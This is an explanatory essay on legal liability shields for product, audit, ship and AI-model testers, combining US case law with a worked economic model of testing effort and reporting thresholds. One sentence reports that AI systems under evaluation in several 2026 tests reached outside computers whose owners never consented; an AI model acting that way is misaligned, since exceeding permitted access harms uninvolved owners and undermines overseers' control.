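# Liability Shields for Safety Testers: Effects on Testing and Care

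## What a tester can be sued for, and what a shield removes

A tester is a person or organization that examines another party's product or system for hazards and reports what it finds. Testers include laboratories that check fire extinguishers, accountants who audit companies, societies that survey ships, and independent evaluators who examine AI models or a developer's safety measures. Buyers, lenders, insurers and regulators rely on testers' reports because they can seldom examine the product or system themselves. If a report is wrong, or the test itself does damage, someone may sue the tester.

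A liability shield is a legal rule that limits or bars lawsuits against testers. In the United States, the SAFETY Act caps liability for approved anti-terrorism technology, and a federal bill of July 2026 would make licensed AI evaluators immune from most claims. Supporters expect shields to encourage testing, but it is an open question whether they produce more testing, less careful testing, or both. Fear of a ruinous judgment may keep capable testers out of the work or away from the riskiest products, but it may also help make them careful. How much a shield changes the amount of testing or the care taken depends on the liability testers face without one, which for some claims is much less than the sums demanded in court suggest.

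Most suits against testers allege negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Besides proving that the work was careless, the person suing must show that the tester owed them a duty, meaning that the law required the tester to take care to protect people in their position. They must also show causation, meaning that careful work would probably have prevented the harm.

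Many of these suits fail because the court finds that the defendant owed the plaintiff no duty. In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal described duty as "a shorthand expression for the sum total of policy considerations" in favor of protecting the plaintiff. California judges weigh how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct connects to it, whether the conduct deserves moral blame, what burden a duty would impose, what the community would gain or lose, and whether insurance is available. A judge who finds no duty therefore does much the same thing, for one set of facts, as a legislature that enacts a shield.

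### Three kinds of claim

People bring a missed-hazard claim when they suffer injury or loss because a tester overlooked a danger. In January 1963 a fire extinguisher exploded in a Virginia apartment building and injured Allen Hempstead, who was helping to put out a fire. He sued the maker and Underwriters' Laboratories, the non-profit testing company whose label was on the extinguisher.

In a false-alarm claim, the maker complains that an unfavorable report was wrong or unfair and cost it business. The suit may allege defamation, product disparagement or interference with trade. Roofire Alarm Company sued Underwriters' Laboratories and lost without a trial, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed the result in *Roofire Alarm Company v. Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc* (1960). A maker can have a great deal to lose. In the American plumbing trade, building inspectors would not accept a pipe that lacked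 the main trade association's listing, so an unlisted pipe was nearly worthless.

A test-damage claim arises from the test itself. Suppose a security researcher probes a hospital's booking system for flaws and knocks it offline, or opens patient records to prove a flaw is real. The hospital can sue over the outage, and hacking law or the site's terms of service may make the access unlawful even if nothing breaks. A duty of care is easier to establish here because the tester acted directly on someone else's property. AI evaluation adds a variant in which the system being tested reaches outside computers whose owners never agreed to any test, as happened in several tests in 2026.

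The threat of suits by injured users gives a laboratory reason to fail a doubtful product, while the threat of suits by makers gives it reason to pass one. A shield that blocks only one type of suit may therefore change what testers report as well as how carefully they look for hazards. The most important case law comes from missed-hazard claims, and these cases divide first by the kind of loss.

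### When a missed hazard costs money

In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, and certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, when Stern was in fact insolvent. A Stern employee had entered $706,843 of invented sales in the ledger. The auditors never traced the entry to the seventeen invoices behind it, which had no shipping numbers and would have looked suspicious at a glance. They gave Stern thirty-two certified copies of the balance sheet, knowing that it would show them to banks and other creditors but not knowing which ones. Ultramares Corporation, a finance company, relied on one copy to lend Stern money, lost the money when Stern collapsed, and sued the auditors. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

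In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), the New York Court of Appeals agreed that the evidence supported a finding of negligence but rejected the negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless slip would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A lender who had no contract with the accountants could not recover for an honest mistake. According to EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*, Touche could still be held liable for fraud. Cardozo defined fraud fairly broadly, to include claiming knowledge that one does not have.

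Cardozo had to distinguish the case from an earlier decision of his own court, *Glanzer v. Shepard*. A seller of beans had hired public weighers and told them to give the buyer a copy of the weight certificate. The certificate was wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the court held the weighers liable. Cardozo reasoned that the whole purpose of the weighers' job was to inform this one buyer, whereas the audit served mainly Stern, who might show it to anyone. On this view, a tester can owe a duty to a stranger if it knows who the stranger is and what the report is for.

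Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts states that idea as a general rule. The Restatement is a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. It is not a statute, but courts often adopt it. Section 552 covers negligent misrepresentation, which the California Court of Appeal defined in *Yanase v. Automobile Club of So. Cal* (1989) as making a false statement that one honestly believes but has no reasonable ground to believe. Someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in business is liable for their financial losses, but only to a limited group whom the supplier meant to inform or knew the client would inform. The law firm Severson gives the example of a shopper who objected to a certificate that chickens had been humanely raised. The shopper had no bodily injury to sue over, and so had to fit within the narrow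 class that may recover for commercial misinformation.

States differ on who is owed a duty of care. In an opinion reproduced in Harvard's *B. Economic Harm*, a Massachusetts court refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an audit report, partly because the client supplies the figures and then controls who sees the report. New Jersey's highest court had instead based an auditor's duty on foreseeable reliance in 1983. That approach helps explain why New Jersey later took an unusually broad view of a tester's duty to patients.

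### When a missed hazard causes injury

Cardozo had also written the opinion that let strangers sue manufacturers. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), a wheel made of defective wood collapsed and injured a man who had bought his car from a dealer. The carmaker was liable although it had no contract with him, because a badly made car is foreseeably dangerous to whoever drives it. In *Ultramares* he declined to extend that reasoning to auditors, because the carmaker had released a physical force and the auditors had released only words. A product tester falls between the two, since its label consists of words but the labeled product can explode. *Liability of a Testing Company to Third Parties*, a law-review note on this problem, begins from Cardozo's warning about accountants.

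The main rule for physical harm is section 324A of the Restatement, on negligent undertaking. It applies to anyone who agrees, for pay, for free or for charity, to perform a service for another party and who should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third persons. A third person physically harmed by careless performance can recover if the carelessness increased the risk, the service provider had taken over a duty that its client owed to the third person, or the harm came about because the client or the third person relied on the service. The rule does not cover financial loss alone.

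Hempstead's suit raised the question of whether this rule applied to testing laboratories. Underwriters' Laboratories had more than 375,000 products on its published lists. It tested a product against its own standards before listing it, let manufacturers attach its label, and sent representatives to factories to check the manufacturers' inspections. It argued that it owed Hempstead nothing because it had no contract with him, and that it did not approve "designs". The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corporation* (1967), found no earlier decision on a testing company's liability and had to predict what Virginia's courts would do. Judge Steel thought the point about designs was a quibble, since a listing plainly signals approval. The county's fire code also allowed county officials to rely on the listing when choosing extinguishers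 for apartment buildings.

The judge concluded that section 324A would probably apply and let the case proceed toward trial. He assumed for the ruling that Underwriters' Laboratories had been negligent, but did not find that it was. The company could still contest causation. It said the extinguisher failed because the manufacturer had brazed the metal badly, which no review of the design would have prevented.

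How far the duty reaches depends on what a careless approval is compared with. In the ruling, Judge Steel compared it with a careful one and said that it obviously increased the risk to Hempstead. By that comparison, nearly every negligent pass increases risk. If the comparison were with no test of the extinguisher, the increase would be less obvious, because a poor test may leave users no worse off. It leaves them worse off if they or a fire inspector would otherwise have been more cautious, and then the claim rests on reliance.

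Two years later a California shopper brought a different kind of claim. She bought a pair of shoes, wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was badly hurt. *Good Housekeeping* magazine had let the shoes carry its "Consumers' Guaranty Seal" in exchange for payment and advertising, and she said she had bought them because of the seal. She alleged that the magazine's publisher, Hearst, had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. The California Court of Appeal, in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation. It used section 311 of the Restatement, the bodily-harm counterpart of section 552, under which a person who carelessly gives false information is liable for physical injury to those who reasonably act on it. Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and to persuade people to buy them, so it had little ground to object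 when someone relied on the endorsement.

The court refused, however, to apply strict liability, which requires payment for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The judges reasoned that an endorser has at most examined samples and should not be liable for a single pair that was made defectively. They decided only that the shopper's case could proceed, and left for trial whether new shoes are so well known to be slippery that she should have taken care. Later judges have kept the precedent narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal called it the only reported California decision to hold a publisher liable for a product advertised in its pages, and found that its own case was different.

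Hearst also argued that its liability should be limited to the replacement or refund that the seal promised. The court held that such a limit governs the contract but does not affect a claim for personal injury. So a tester may be able to agree on a liability cap with its client, but small print on the label will not necessarily bind the people who get hurt. Dependable protection against their claims has to come from judges or a statute.

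### Why courts disagree about strangers

Courts have disagreed most sharply over the American Association of Blood Banks, which in the early 1980s set standards for donated blood and inspected its members. No approved test could detect HIV in blood until 1985, but blood banks could have tested for a hepatitis B antibody that many people at high risk of AIDS carried. The association declined to recommend this surrogate test.

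William Snyder contracted HIV from platelets he received during heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984. He sued the hospital, the blood center, several doctors and the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for blood banks and inspected them. The other defendants settled or obtained dismissals. The jury found the association negligent and assigned it 30 percent of $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the award in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), although the association had never handled the blood or dealt with Snyder. The majority pointed to the power the association had sought and won over blood banks. The blood center's director called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". State officials accepted its inspection reports in place of their own, and a blood bank that failed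 its inspection could lose its license. The judges also said that by 1984 the association knew or should have known that a transfusion could transmit a fatal disease.

The California Court of Appeal in *N.N.V.* reached the opposite conclusion about the same association and almost the same months. The plaintiff was a child infected by a transfusion around the time of surgery in December 1984. Reed Smith (2000), a law firm that compared the decisions, attributes the split largely to how each court framed foreseeability. The New Jersey court considered whether the association should have foreseen that blood could carry AIDS, while the California court considered whether it should have foreseen that the precautions it rejected would reduce the danger. The evidence on the California question conflicted. One expert thought the hepatitis test could have prevented about 21 percent of transfusion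 cases, but others feared that infected people would give blood to get tested.

The child's case also lacked evidence of causation. Nothing in the record indicated that questions about risk or the hepatitis test would have excluded the donor whose blood he received. His blood bank had offered donations from family and friends against the association's advice, so a different recommendation on such donations would have made no difference.

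California's reasoning protects testers from being judged in hindsight, since a scientific dispute always looks clearer after it has ended, but it gives them little certainty in advance. Reed Smith pointed out that an association deciding on a standard cannot know whether a later court will find a duty, so it must either act as though it owes one or risk liability. This supports a written shield, whatever one's view of the merits, because a rule with known terms may reassure testers even where they would usually have won without it.

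The California court also distinguished setting standards from applying them. The earlier case *FNS Mortgage Service Corp. v. Pacific General Group* (1994) concerned the plumbing association whose listing decided whether a pipe could sell. The association had found a manufacturer's plastic pipes defective because they used recycled material and were too thin, but it kept them on its list. A California court held it subject to liability under section 324A. The complaint in the blood case was about a general recommendation, and nobody claimed that the blood bank association had wrongly inspected or accredited a particular blood bank. An AI evaluator who examines a named model and reports on it looks closer to the pipe inspector, and a group that publishes advice on how to evaluate models looks closer to the standard-setter, though no decision cited here tests that comparison.

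Bexis (2022), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, found that courts had rejected most of the suits he collected against certifiers and standard-setters. One suit, from 2020, followed a death involving furniture that tipped over, and targeted the trade group and the standards body behind a voluntary safety standard. The judge found that they owed no duty to the users of other companies' furniture and thought that courts would look to the manufacturer as the party mainly responsible. In another, the city of Charleston, West Virginia, and others sued the body that accredits hospitals over its advice on prescribing drugs, and the judge rejected a duty to the public at large. Bexis treats *Snyder* as an exception for associations to which a state has in effect handed its own authority. The blog takes the defendants' side throughout, but it lists many dismissals.

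Causation further limits claims, because a tester is often one check among several, and the more checks there are, the harder it is to show that the tester's mistake caused the harm. A man with a false identity twice failed to keep a certificate from the commission that vets foreign-trained doctors, but succeeded on his third attempt. His former patients sued the commission. The appeals court that reversed their class certification noted that he had also deceived many others, including residency programs, state medical boards and hospitals.

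These cases involve a disagreement about how testers respond to the threat of suits. The *N.N.V.* judges believed that liability would chill scientific debate and might provoke hasty recommendations. The New Jersey Supreme Court heard the same argument from the same association and gave more weight to the danger to patients. In the pipe case, the plumbing association warned that it would stop inspecting and certifying products if it had to pay, and the court did not accept that as a reason to excuse it. These arguments are predictions about behavior, and courts can decide a case on such a prediction without finding out whether it is true.

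### What a shield takes away

The sinking of a cruise ship helps show what an immunity removes. The American Bureau of Shipping is a classification society, a private body that writes rules for building ships and surveys ships against them. In 1984 it surveyed a car ferry that its owner, Sundance Cruises, had converted for cruises along the west coast of North America. The Bureau issued safety certificates on behalf of the Bahamas, where the owner was registering the ship, and a separate classification certificate, which the owner needed to get insurance. On June 29 the ship hit a rock off British Columbia. Water spread through two holes in a bulkhead that should have been watertight and through drainage pipes that should have had valves. The surveyors had reported neither fault. Some passengers and crew were injured, and the ship was a total loss. The owner, which had agreed to pay the Bureau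 $85,000, sued it for $264 million.

In *Sundance Cruises Corporation v. the American Bureau of Shipping* (1993), the Second Circuit ruled for the surveyors on two grounds. A Bahamian statute gave persons authorized to act under it immunity from suit for anything they did in good faith, and the court applied this immunity to the official safety certificates. The immunity did not cover the classification certificate, which served private purposes, but the owner lost that claim under ordinary law because an owner could not treat such a certificate as a guarantee that its own ship was sound. The claim was about 3,100 times the fee, which the judges took as strong evidence that neither side had meant the surveyors to bear the risk. They also thought the classification industry could not survive with liability so far out of proportion to its fees.

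Much of the $264 million was unrecoverable even without the Bahamian statute, because maritime law barred the owner from suing in negligence for the loss of the ship itself. But the trial judge thought two claims raised real factual disputes, and he would have let them continue if the surveyors had not been immune. One was for breach of contract, and the other was to recover what the owner had paid to people injured in the sinking. The statute removed these two claims, the second of which concerned injuries to people who had not chosen the Bahamian flag.

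A shield's exceptions matter as much as its scope. The Bahamian immunity covers only acts in good faith, so it would protect a surveyor who carelessly overlooked a hole but not one who knowingly certified an unsafe ship. Other statutes withhold protection for gross negligence or for willful misconduct, which usually means intentional wrongdoing or disregard of an obvious and great risk. Injured people have difficulty using such exceptions. The Sundance ship had two unreported safety violations, yet the trial judge found no evidence of gross negligence. In *Snyder*, one dissenting justice wanted to hold the blood bank association liable only for failing to act in good faith, a standard that the jury's finding of ordinary negligence would not have met. The majority rejected that limit because no statute had created the association or given it a public mandate, and it answered to no branch of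 government. The Bahamas, by contrast, had formally named the American Bureau of Shipping as one of six societies that could survey ships on its behalf.

Shields take several forms and differ in whom they protect. Some of the best-known protect a product's maker or supplier rather than the tester.

| Form and example | Protects | Against | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap: the US SAFETY Act | Sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology | Damages above a set amount | Damages up to the cap remain payable |
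| Immunity: the Bahamian shipping statute | Surveyors acting for the government | Suits over official certificates | Acts without good faith; private certificates |
| Immunity: California's blood-bank statute | Blood banks, as suppliers | Strict liability for infected blood | Negligence claims remain |
| Safe harbor: a company's promise to security researchers | Researchers who keep to its conditions | Suits by that company over access to its systems | Conduct outside the conditions; claims by anyone else |
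| Defense: compliance with an industry standard | Makers | Product-liability suits | The maker must raise it and prove compliance |

A cap on damages leaves the right to sue in place, so a court may still examine what the tester did. An immunity can end the case before that examination happens. A safe harbor binds only whoever made the promise or enacted the rule, which is a serious weakness if a test reaches a third party's computers. A defense may defeat the claim, but it does not spare the defendant the cost of the lawsuit.

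The blood-bank statute protects suppliers and does not concern anyone who tests or accredits blood banks. In *Klaus v. Alameda-Contra Costa Medical Ass'n Blood Bank, Inc.* (1976), a man sued a nonprofit blood bank on strict liability, saying that infected blood had given him hepatitis. The California Court of Appeal held that the legislature had barred that theory. When a California court later ruled for the blood bank association, it did so on the separate ground that the association owed the patient no duty.

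A shield for the tester leaves an injured person free to sue the maker, who designed the product and usually profits from it. A shield for the maker of an approved product turns the tester's approval into a legal benefit, which gives the maker a reason to seek out a tester who will grant approval. The two shields can also combine. Bexis notes that compliance with an industry standard is a defense for makers in most states. Where that defense succeeds and the body that set the standard owes no duty to users, an injured person may lose suits against both.

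Bankruptcy can have the same effect even when no rule protects the maker. Some makers are judgment-proof, meaning they have too few assets and too little insurance to pay the damages a court could award. After a French manufacturer of defective breast implants collapsed, women who had received the implants sued the body that had certified its quality system. If the tester is immune, plaintiffs in that position may be paid nothing.

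Court records reveal less about what testers choose to examine, because no one sues over a test that was never carried out. Block (2012), in *Legal Lookout*, suggests that classification societies might avoid old or inherently risky ships if a mistake could make them heavily liable. He mentions Spain's unsuccessful attempt to make the American Bureau of Shipping pay for the oil spill from the tanker *Prestige*, which the society had approved for operation. If he is right, the threat of lawsuits would drive inspectors away from the ships that most need inspection. Block, a lawyer, is making a prediction and gives no figures on how many ships the societies have turned away.

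## How a shield changes the choice to test and the effort spent

Block's prediction about risky ships concerns whether inspectors take on the work, whereas most of the lawsuits concerned how well testers did it. Economists who study accident law also separate these two decisions. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) called them the level of activity and the level of care. A motorist's activity level is how many miles they drive, and their care is how attentively they drive. Under a negligence rule, careful motorists pay nothing for the accidents they still cause, so they ignore those accidents when deciding how much to drive. Shavell concluded that the rule can produce the right level of care and still allow too much driving. Strict liability makes motorists pay for every accident they cause, so they consider accidents in both decisions.

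Unlike extra driving, an extra test usually prevents harm. A strictly liable tester pays for the hazards it misses but receives nothing for the harm it prevents unless its fee reflects that benefit, so strict liability can lead to too little testing. A liability shield makes a tester more willing to accept a job but gives it less reason to do the job well. An example with invented numbers shows how these two effects can balance.

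### A worked example

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a product contains a dangerous flaw, which will cause $100 million of harm if the tester misses it. A tester that makes no effort finds nothing, and each additional $139,000 of effort halves the chance that a flaw gets through. If *e* is effort in thousands of dollars, the chance that a flaw exists and the tester misses it is

*p*(*e*) = 0.02 · exp(−*e*/200),

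where exp is the exponential function. If the tester pays for the harm up to a limit *D*, also in thousands of dollars, its expected total cost is

*C*(*e*) = *e* + *p*(*e*) · *D*.

This follows the standard formula in Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005), which adds the cost of care to the harm multiplied by its probability. When the injurer pays for the whole harm, its cost equals society's, so it chooses the level of care that is best overall.

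Assume for now that the tester pays for every miss, however careful it was, and cares only about its average cost. It accepts a job if the fee covers its lowest possible total cost. It then adds effort until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected liability. Under full liability, the first dollar of effort saves $10. The saving shrinks in proportion to the chance of a miss, so it falls to $1 once that chance has dropped to a tenth of its starting value, or 0.2 percent. Reaching that point takes $461,000 of effort, and the tester still expects to pay $200,000 for the remaining misses, so its total expected cost is $661,000.

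Under a $20 million cap, the first dollar spent on testing saves only $2, so the tester stops when it has halved the chance of a miss. In general, its best level of effort is *e* = 200 · ln(*D*/10,000), where ln is the natural logarithm. If the limit is $10 million or less, liability gives the tester no reason to make any effort, because even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar.

| Situation | Effort | Tester's total cost | Chance of a missed flaw | Expected harm |
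|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | None | None | 2% | $2 million |
| Full liability for $100 million | $461,000 | $661,000 | 0.2% | $0.2 million |
| Liability cap of $20 million | $139,000 | $339,000 | 1% | $1 million |
| Immunity | None due to liability | None | 2% | $2 million |
| No shield, but only $2 million of assets and no insurance | None due to liability | $40,000 | 2% | $2 million |
| Immunity with an enforced minimum effort of $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | 0.45% | $0.45 million |

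### How the fee affects the result

If the client will pay no more than $500,000, the fully liable tester expects to lose about $161,000 and declines the job. The product goes untested, so expected harm stays at $2 million. With the $20 million cap, the tester accepts the job and tests less carefully than it would under full liability, but expected harm still falls to $1 million.

At the same $500,000 fee, a higher cap would be better. A tester would accept a cap of just under $45 million and spend almost $300,000 on effort, reducing expected harm to about $0.45 million. Under the $20 million cap, the tester keeps money that it would spend on finding flaws under the higher cap. Raising the fee above $661,000 without any shield would be better still. Compared with the $20 million cap, the additional effort would cost $322,000 and prevent $800,000 of expected harm.

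A fixed fee also affects which products get tested. If the chance of a flaw were 0.5 percent, a fully liable tester's total cost would be $383,000, so it would accept the $500,000 fee. Its work would reduce expected harm by $0.3 million. The product with a 2 percent chance of a flaw, where the same tester could prevent $1.8 million of expected harm, would go untested. Block predicted this pattern for ships, and it depends on the fee not rising with the risk.

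A model of auditing shows how fees might adjust to liability. In *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, Laux and Newman, two accounting researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, modeled an entrepreneur who needs an audit to raise money. If the auditor would owe larger damages for a failed audit, investors are better protected and offer the entrepreneur better terms. The entrepreneur can use that saving to pay the auditor more. Larger damages also lead to a better audit, which makes the project more valuable and the entrepreneur more eager to hire an auditor. In their model, larger damages therefore reduce the share of clients that auditors turn away.

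Legal fees, penalties and lost reputation have the opposite effect in the model, because they do not compensate investors and so do not improve the entrepreneur's terms. A stricter legal regime increases both damages and these other costs, and Laux and Newman predict that auditors will turn away the fewest clients when the regime is moderately strict. By this reasoning, a shield that reduces legal costs should encourage testing more than one that reduces damages.

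The result holds only if the people who would collect damages also finance the client. Someone injured by an exploding fire extinguisher may never have paid its maker anything, so that person's right to sue the tester does not help the maker afford a higher fee. The maker's own liability could lead it to pay more. A maker that expected to pay an average of $2 million in damages for an untested product would pay $661,000 for a test if the tester took over the remaining risk. Temple University (2025) describes a study in which audited companies responded to greater liability of their own by paying higher audit fees. A very low fee may therefore mean that the maker faces little liability.

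A shield may also reduce what people will pay for a report. In Dye's (1993) model in *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth*, the audit fee reflects both the information in the audit and the chance to collect from the auditor if the work was substandard. A shield reduces the value of that chance, so the tester may lose part of its liability savings through a lower fee.

### Testers with few assets

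All this assumes the tester can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were $30,000. In his model, a strictly liable party takes no care if its assets are below a certain threshold, and above that threshold care increases with assets. In the example, the threshold is $10 million.

Suppose a small group that evaluates AI models has $2 million and no insurance. The first dollar it spends on effort saves only 20 cents of expected liability, so the threat of lawsuits gives it no reason to be careful. Immunity would reduce its expected cost by $40,000 and leave its effort unchanged. Its staff might still work hard because they care about the results or want the organization to survive, and immunity would not remove those motives. But immunity would do little to bring such a group into testing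 if something other than the $40,000 was keeping it out.

Some testers can choose to have few assets. Dye (1995), in *Incorporation and the Audit Market*, predicts that when the law lets auditors limit their liability by incorporating, the wealthiest will do so and take money out of their firms. Liability that is full in law may then produce much less effort than the example suggests.

Insurance could put more money at stake, but a tester with few assets has little reason to buy it. If the group with $2 million bought $100 million of coverage, 98 percent of the premium would pay for losses the group would never have had to cover. A government could require the coverage, and under the SAFETY Act the government sets the amount. The effect on care would depend on whether the insurer can observe the tester's effort. If it can and sets the premium accordingly, the tester spends the full $461,000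 on effort and pays a premium of $200,000. If it cannot and covers every loss, the tester has no reason to make any effort, and testing finds nothing. The premium must then rise to $2 million to cover the expected harm, about three times the combined cost of effort and insurance when the insurer can observe effort.

Requiring testers to hold a minimum amount of assets may also keep out parties that ought to take part, as Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. A tester with $5 million could easily cover the $200,000 in expected harm from a careful test, but a rule based on the worst possible loss would exclude that tester.

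Regulators can also require effort directly. An immune tester that must spend at least $300,000 has about a 0.45 percent chance of missing a flaw, whether it is rich or poor, and will accept the $500,000 fee. Expected harm is then about $0.45 million, compared with $1 million under the $20 million cap. The rule works only if the regulator knows what effort is useful and can check that the tester made it, since a tester could spend $300,000 on work unlikely to find the flaw. Because the tester is immune, injured people also have no claim against it.

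### What changes when careful testers owe nothing

The example so far uses strict liability, but most real suits against testers allege negligence. Suppose courts required $461,000 of effort and always judged correctly whether a tester had met that standard. A tester that spent this amount would owe nothing if it still missed a flaw. It would take the job for the $500,000 fee, and expected harm would be $0.2 million without any shield. Much of the case for a shield therefore depends on how much real courts err in setting the standard or judging whether a tester met it.

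A cap also works differently under a negligence rule. A tester can spend $461,000 and avoid liability, or spend less and pay for its misses. In the example, the first option is cheaper if the tester has at least $37 million to lose, so a $40 million cap would leave effort unchanged. With a $20 million cap, it would be cheaper for the tester to be negligent, spending $139,000 on effort and facing $200,000 in expected liability. Shavell proved more generally that parties begin to take full care under negligence when their assets are still smaller than the harm they could cause.

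Under that $20 million cap, a less demanding legal standard would lead the tester to put in more effort. The tester would meet a standard that required spending $330,000, because being negligent would cost it $339,000, but it would ignore one that required $461,000. *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality* reports a similar effect in a model of auditors with different abilities, where raising the required quality leads some low-skilled auditors to do worse work.

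These comparisons depend partly on whether the model assumes that care uses up the party's money. Shavell's 1986 model treats care as effort that does not. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines how the comparison between negligence and strict liability changes with that assumption. A tester's care consists mostly of spending on salaries and equipment, which leaves the tester with less money to pay a judgment.

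### Court errors and legal costs

Testers may not know how much care a court will require. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, showed that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. A careless party may escape liability, which weakens its reason to take care. But extra care lowers the chance that a court will find the party negligent, which gives it a reason to take more care than it should.

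Suppose a tester has already spent $461,000, and a court would have a 50% chance of finding it negligent if it missed a flaw. Spending another $10,000 would save the tester about $5,000 by making a miss less likely. The tester will spend the extra money if doing so also saves more than $5,000 by making a finding of negligence less likely. With $200,000 of expected harm remaining, the chance of that finding must fall by more than 2.5 percentage points. If effort could not change the 50% chance, the tester would spend only $322,000.

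Auditing may be an example of excessive care. Pritchard (2005) quotes William McDonough, then head of the US audit regulator, as saying that fear of lawsuits may lead some auditors to do excessive work. But McDonough had a reason to blame lawsuits, because he was defending his agency against complaints about the cost of its rules. Calfee and Craswell found that when vague standards lead to too much care, the best level of damages can be lower than the harm, which supports a cap on damages. A cap makes the problem worse if the standards lead to too little care.

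Legal costs may deter even a tester that expects to win. Peecher and Zhou (2025) warn auditors that clients and others may sue them even after a high-quality audit that followed every standard. Suppose our tester has a 5 percent chance of facing a groundless suit that costs $3 million to defend. This adds $150,000 to its expected costs, so a careful tester under the negligence rule needs a fee of $611,000. It declines the $500,000 job, although the risk of groundless suits gives it no additional reason to be careful. A shield that ended such suits early could lead it to take the job without reducing its effort, whereas a cap on damages would not reduce its defense costs. Peecher and Zhou also find that auditors tend to underestimate the risk of litigation. If other testers do the same, fear of lawsuits may deter fewer of them than we would expect from this calculation.

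Suits are expensive for society too. Estimates in Shavell's survey suggest that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. He considers suits worthwhile only when the harm they prevent, minus the cost of the extra care, exceeds the expected cost of litigation. In the example, suits easily meet this condition if a tester works carefully only because of the threat of suits. Full effort prevents $1.8 million of expected harm and costs $461,000, while litigation that cost as much as the damages would add $200,000 on average.

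### Reputation and fear of large losses

A tester may lose business after a public mistake, and this can motivate effort just as damages can. An immune tester that would lose $20 million of future profit after a miss will spend $139,000, the same as a tester with a $20 million cap and no reputation to protect. A new or small tester has less future business to lose, so this motive may be weak in the same organizations that have few assets.

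Reputation also encourages care only if clients can tell careful testers from careless ones. Shavell compared diners who know how clean each restaurant is with diners who know only the average. When diners know only the average, a careful restaurant cannot charge more, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to take care. Testers are hard to compare when hazards are rare. In the example, completing twenty tests without a harmful miss would be weak evidence of care, because a tester that made no effort would have about a two-thirds chance of doing so, compared with 96 percent for a fully careful tester.

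Risk aversion supports a modest cap. A tester that would rather pay a certain $200,000 than face a 0.2 percent chance of losing $100 million will charge more than $661,000 for the job. In his 2005 survey, Shavell shows that if such a party cannot buy insurance, the best level of damages is somewhat below the harm. If the limit fell from $100 million to $90 million, the tester would spend $21,000 less on effort and expected harm would rise by $22,000, a net loss of about $1,000. A $20 million limit would produce a net loss of $478,000 compared with a test under full liability. The case for even a modest cap is weaker if insurers can observe effort, because the tester can then insure against the large loss and still have a reason to be careful.

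### False alarms and missed hazards

A tester also has to decide what to report when the evidence is unclear. Suppose passing a dangerous product would cause $100 million in harm, failing a safe one would cost its maker $5 million, and the tester must pay for either mistake. If *q* is the chance that the product is dangerous, the tester's expected liability is *q* × $100 million for passing it and (1 − *q*) × $5 million for failing it. The tester fails the product when *q* exceeds 5/105, or about 5 percent. Since the tester's payments match the actual harms, this is also the best threshold for society.

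A $20 million cap on damages for missed hazards raises the threshold for failing a product from 5 percent to 20 percent, so the tester would pass a product that it thought had a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. With immunity only for missed hazards, the tester would have no liability-related reason to fail anything, and with immunity only for false alarms, it would fail a product on the slightest suspicion. A single $20 million cap on both kinds of claim has the same effect as a cap on missed hazards alone, because it leaves the $5 million claim unchanged. To keep the threshold at 5 percent, a shield would have to reduce both payments in the same proportion, for example to $20 million and $1 million.

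A tester's lack of assets also distorts its reports. A tester with $2 million could lose no more than that whether it passed a dangerous product or failed a safe one, so it would pass any product it thought was less than 50 percent likely to be dangerous. Immunity from both kinds of claim would remove this distortion, but reports might then depend more on whether the tester hoped the maker would hire it again. These thresholds would be lower if makers often lost their suits, as Roofire did.

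### When people rely on a weak test

The comparison between a capped test and no test used the same assumed harm from a flaw, $100 million, in both cases. But a passing result can increase the harm, because more people may use the product or users may take fewer precautions. Regulators may also stop making their own checks, as New Jersey officials did when they accepted the blood bank association's inspection reports instead.

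Testing under the $20 million cap halves the chance of a missed flaw from 2 percent to 1 percent. If reliance on the result doubles the harm a flaw would cause, expected harm returns to $2 million, the same as with no test. If reliance more than doubles the harm, expected harm is higher than with no test. With immunity and no other reason for effort, any additional reliance raises expected harm above the no-test level. With the enforced minimum of $300,000, the harm from a flaw could increase about 4.5 times before expected harm exceeded that level.

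Greater use of a product also has benefits, so more expected harm does not always leave people worse off. In Shavell's analysis, buyers who know the risk that remains after a seller takes care buy the right amount, while those who underestimate it buy too much. A weak test does the most damage when users take a pass as evidence of thorough testing. In the example, they might assume a 0.2 percent chance of a missed flaw when the true figure is 1 percent.

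A cap also removes the tester's incentive to increase its effort as reliance grows. If greater reliance tripled the harm to $300 million, a fully liable tester would raise its spending on effort to $680,000 and keep expected harm at $0.2 million, but the tester would need a fee of at least $880,000. A tester with a $20 million cap would still spend $139,000, and expected harm would rise to $3 million.

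## The SAFETY Act: capped liability for anti-terrorism technology

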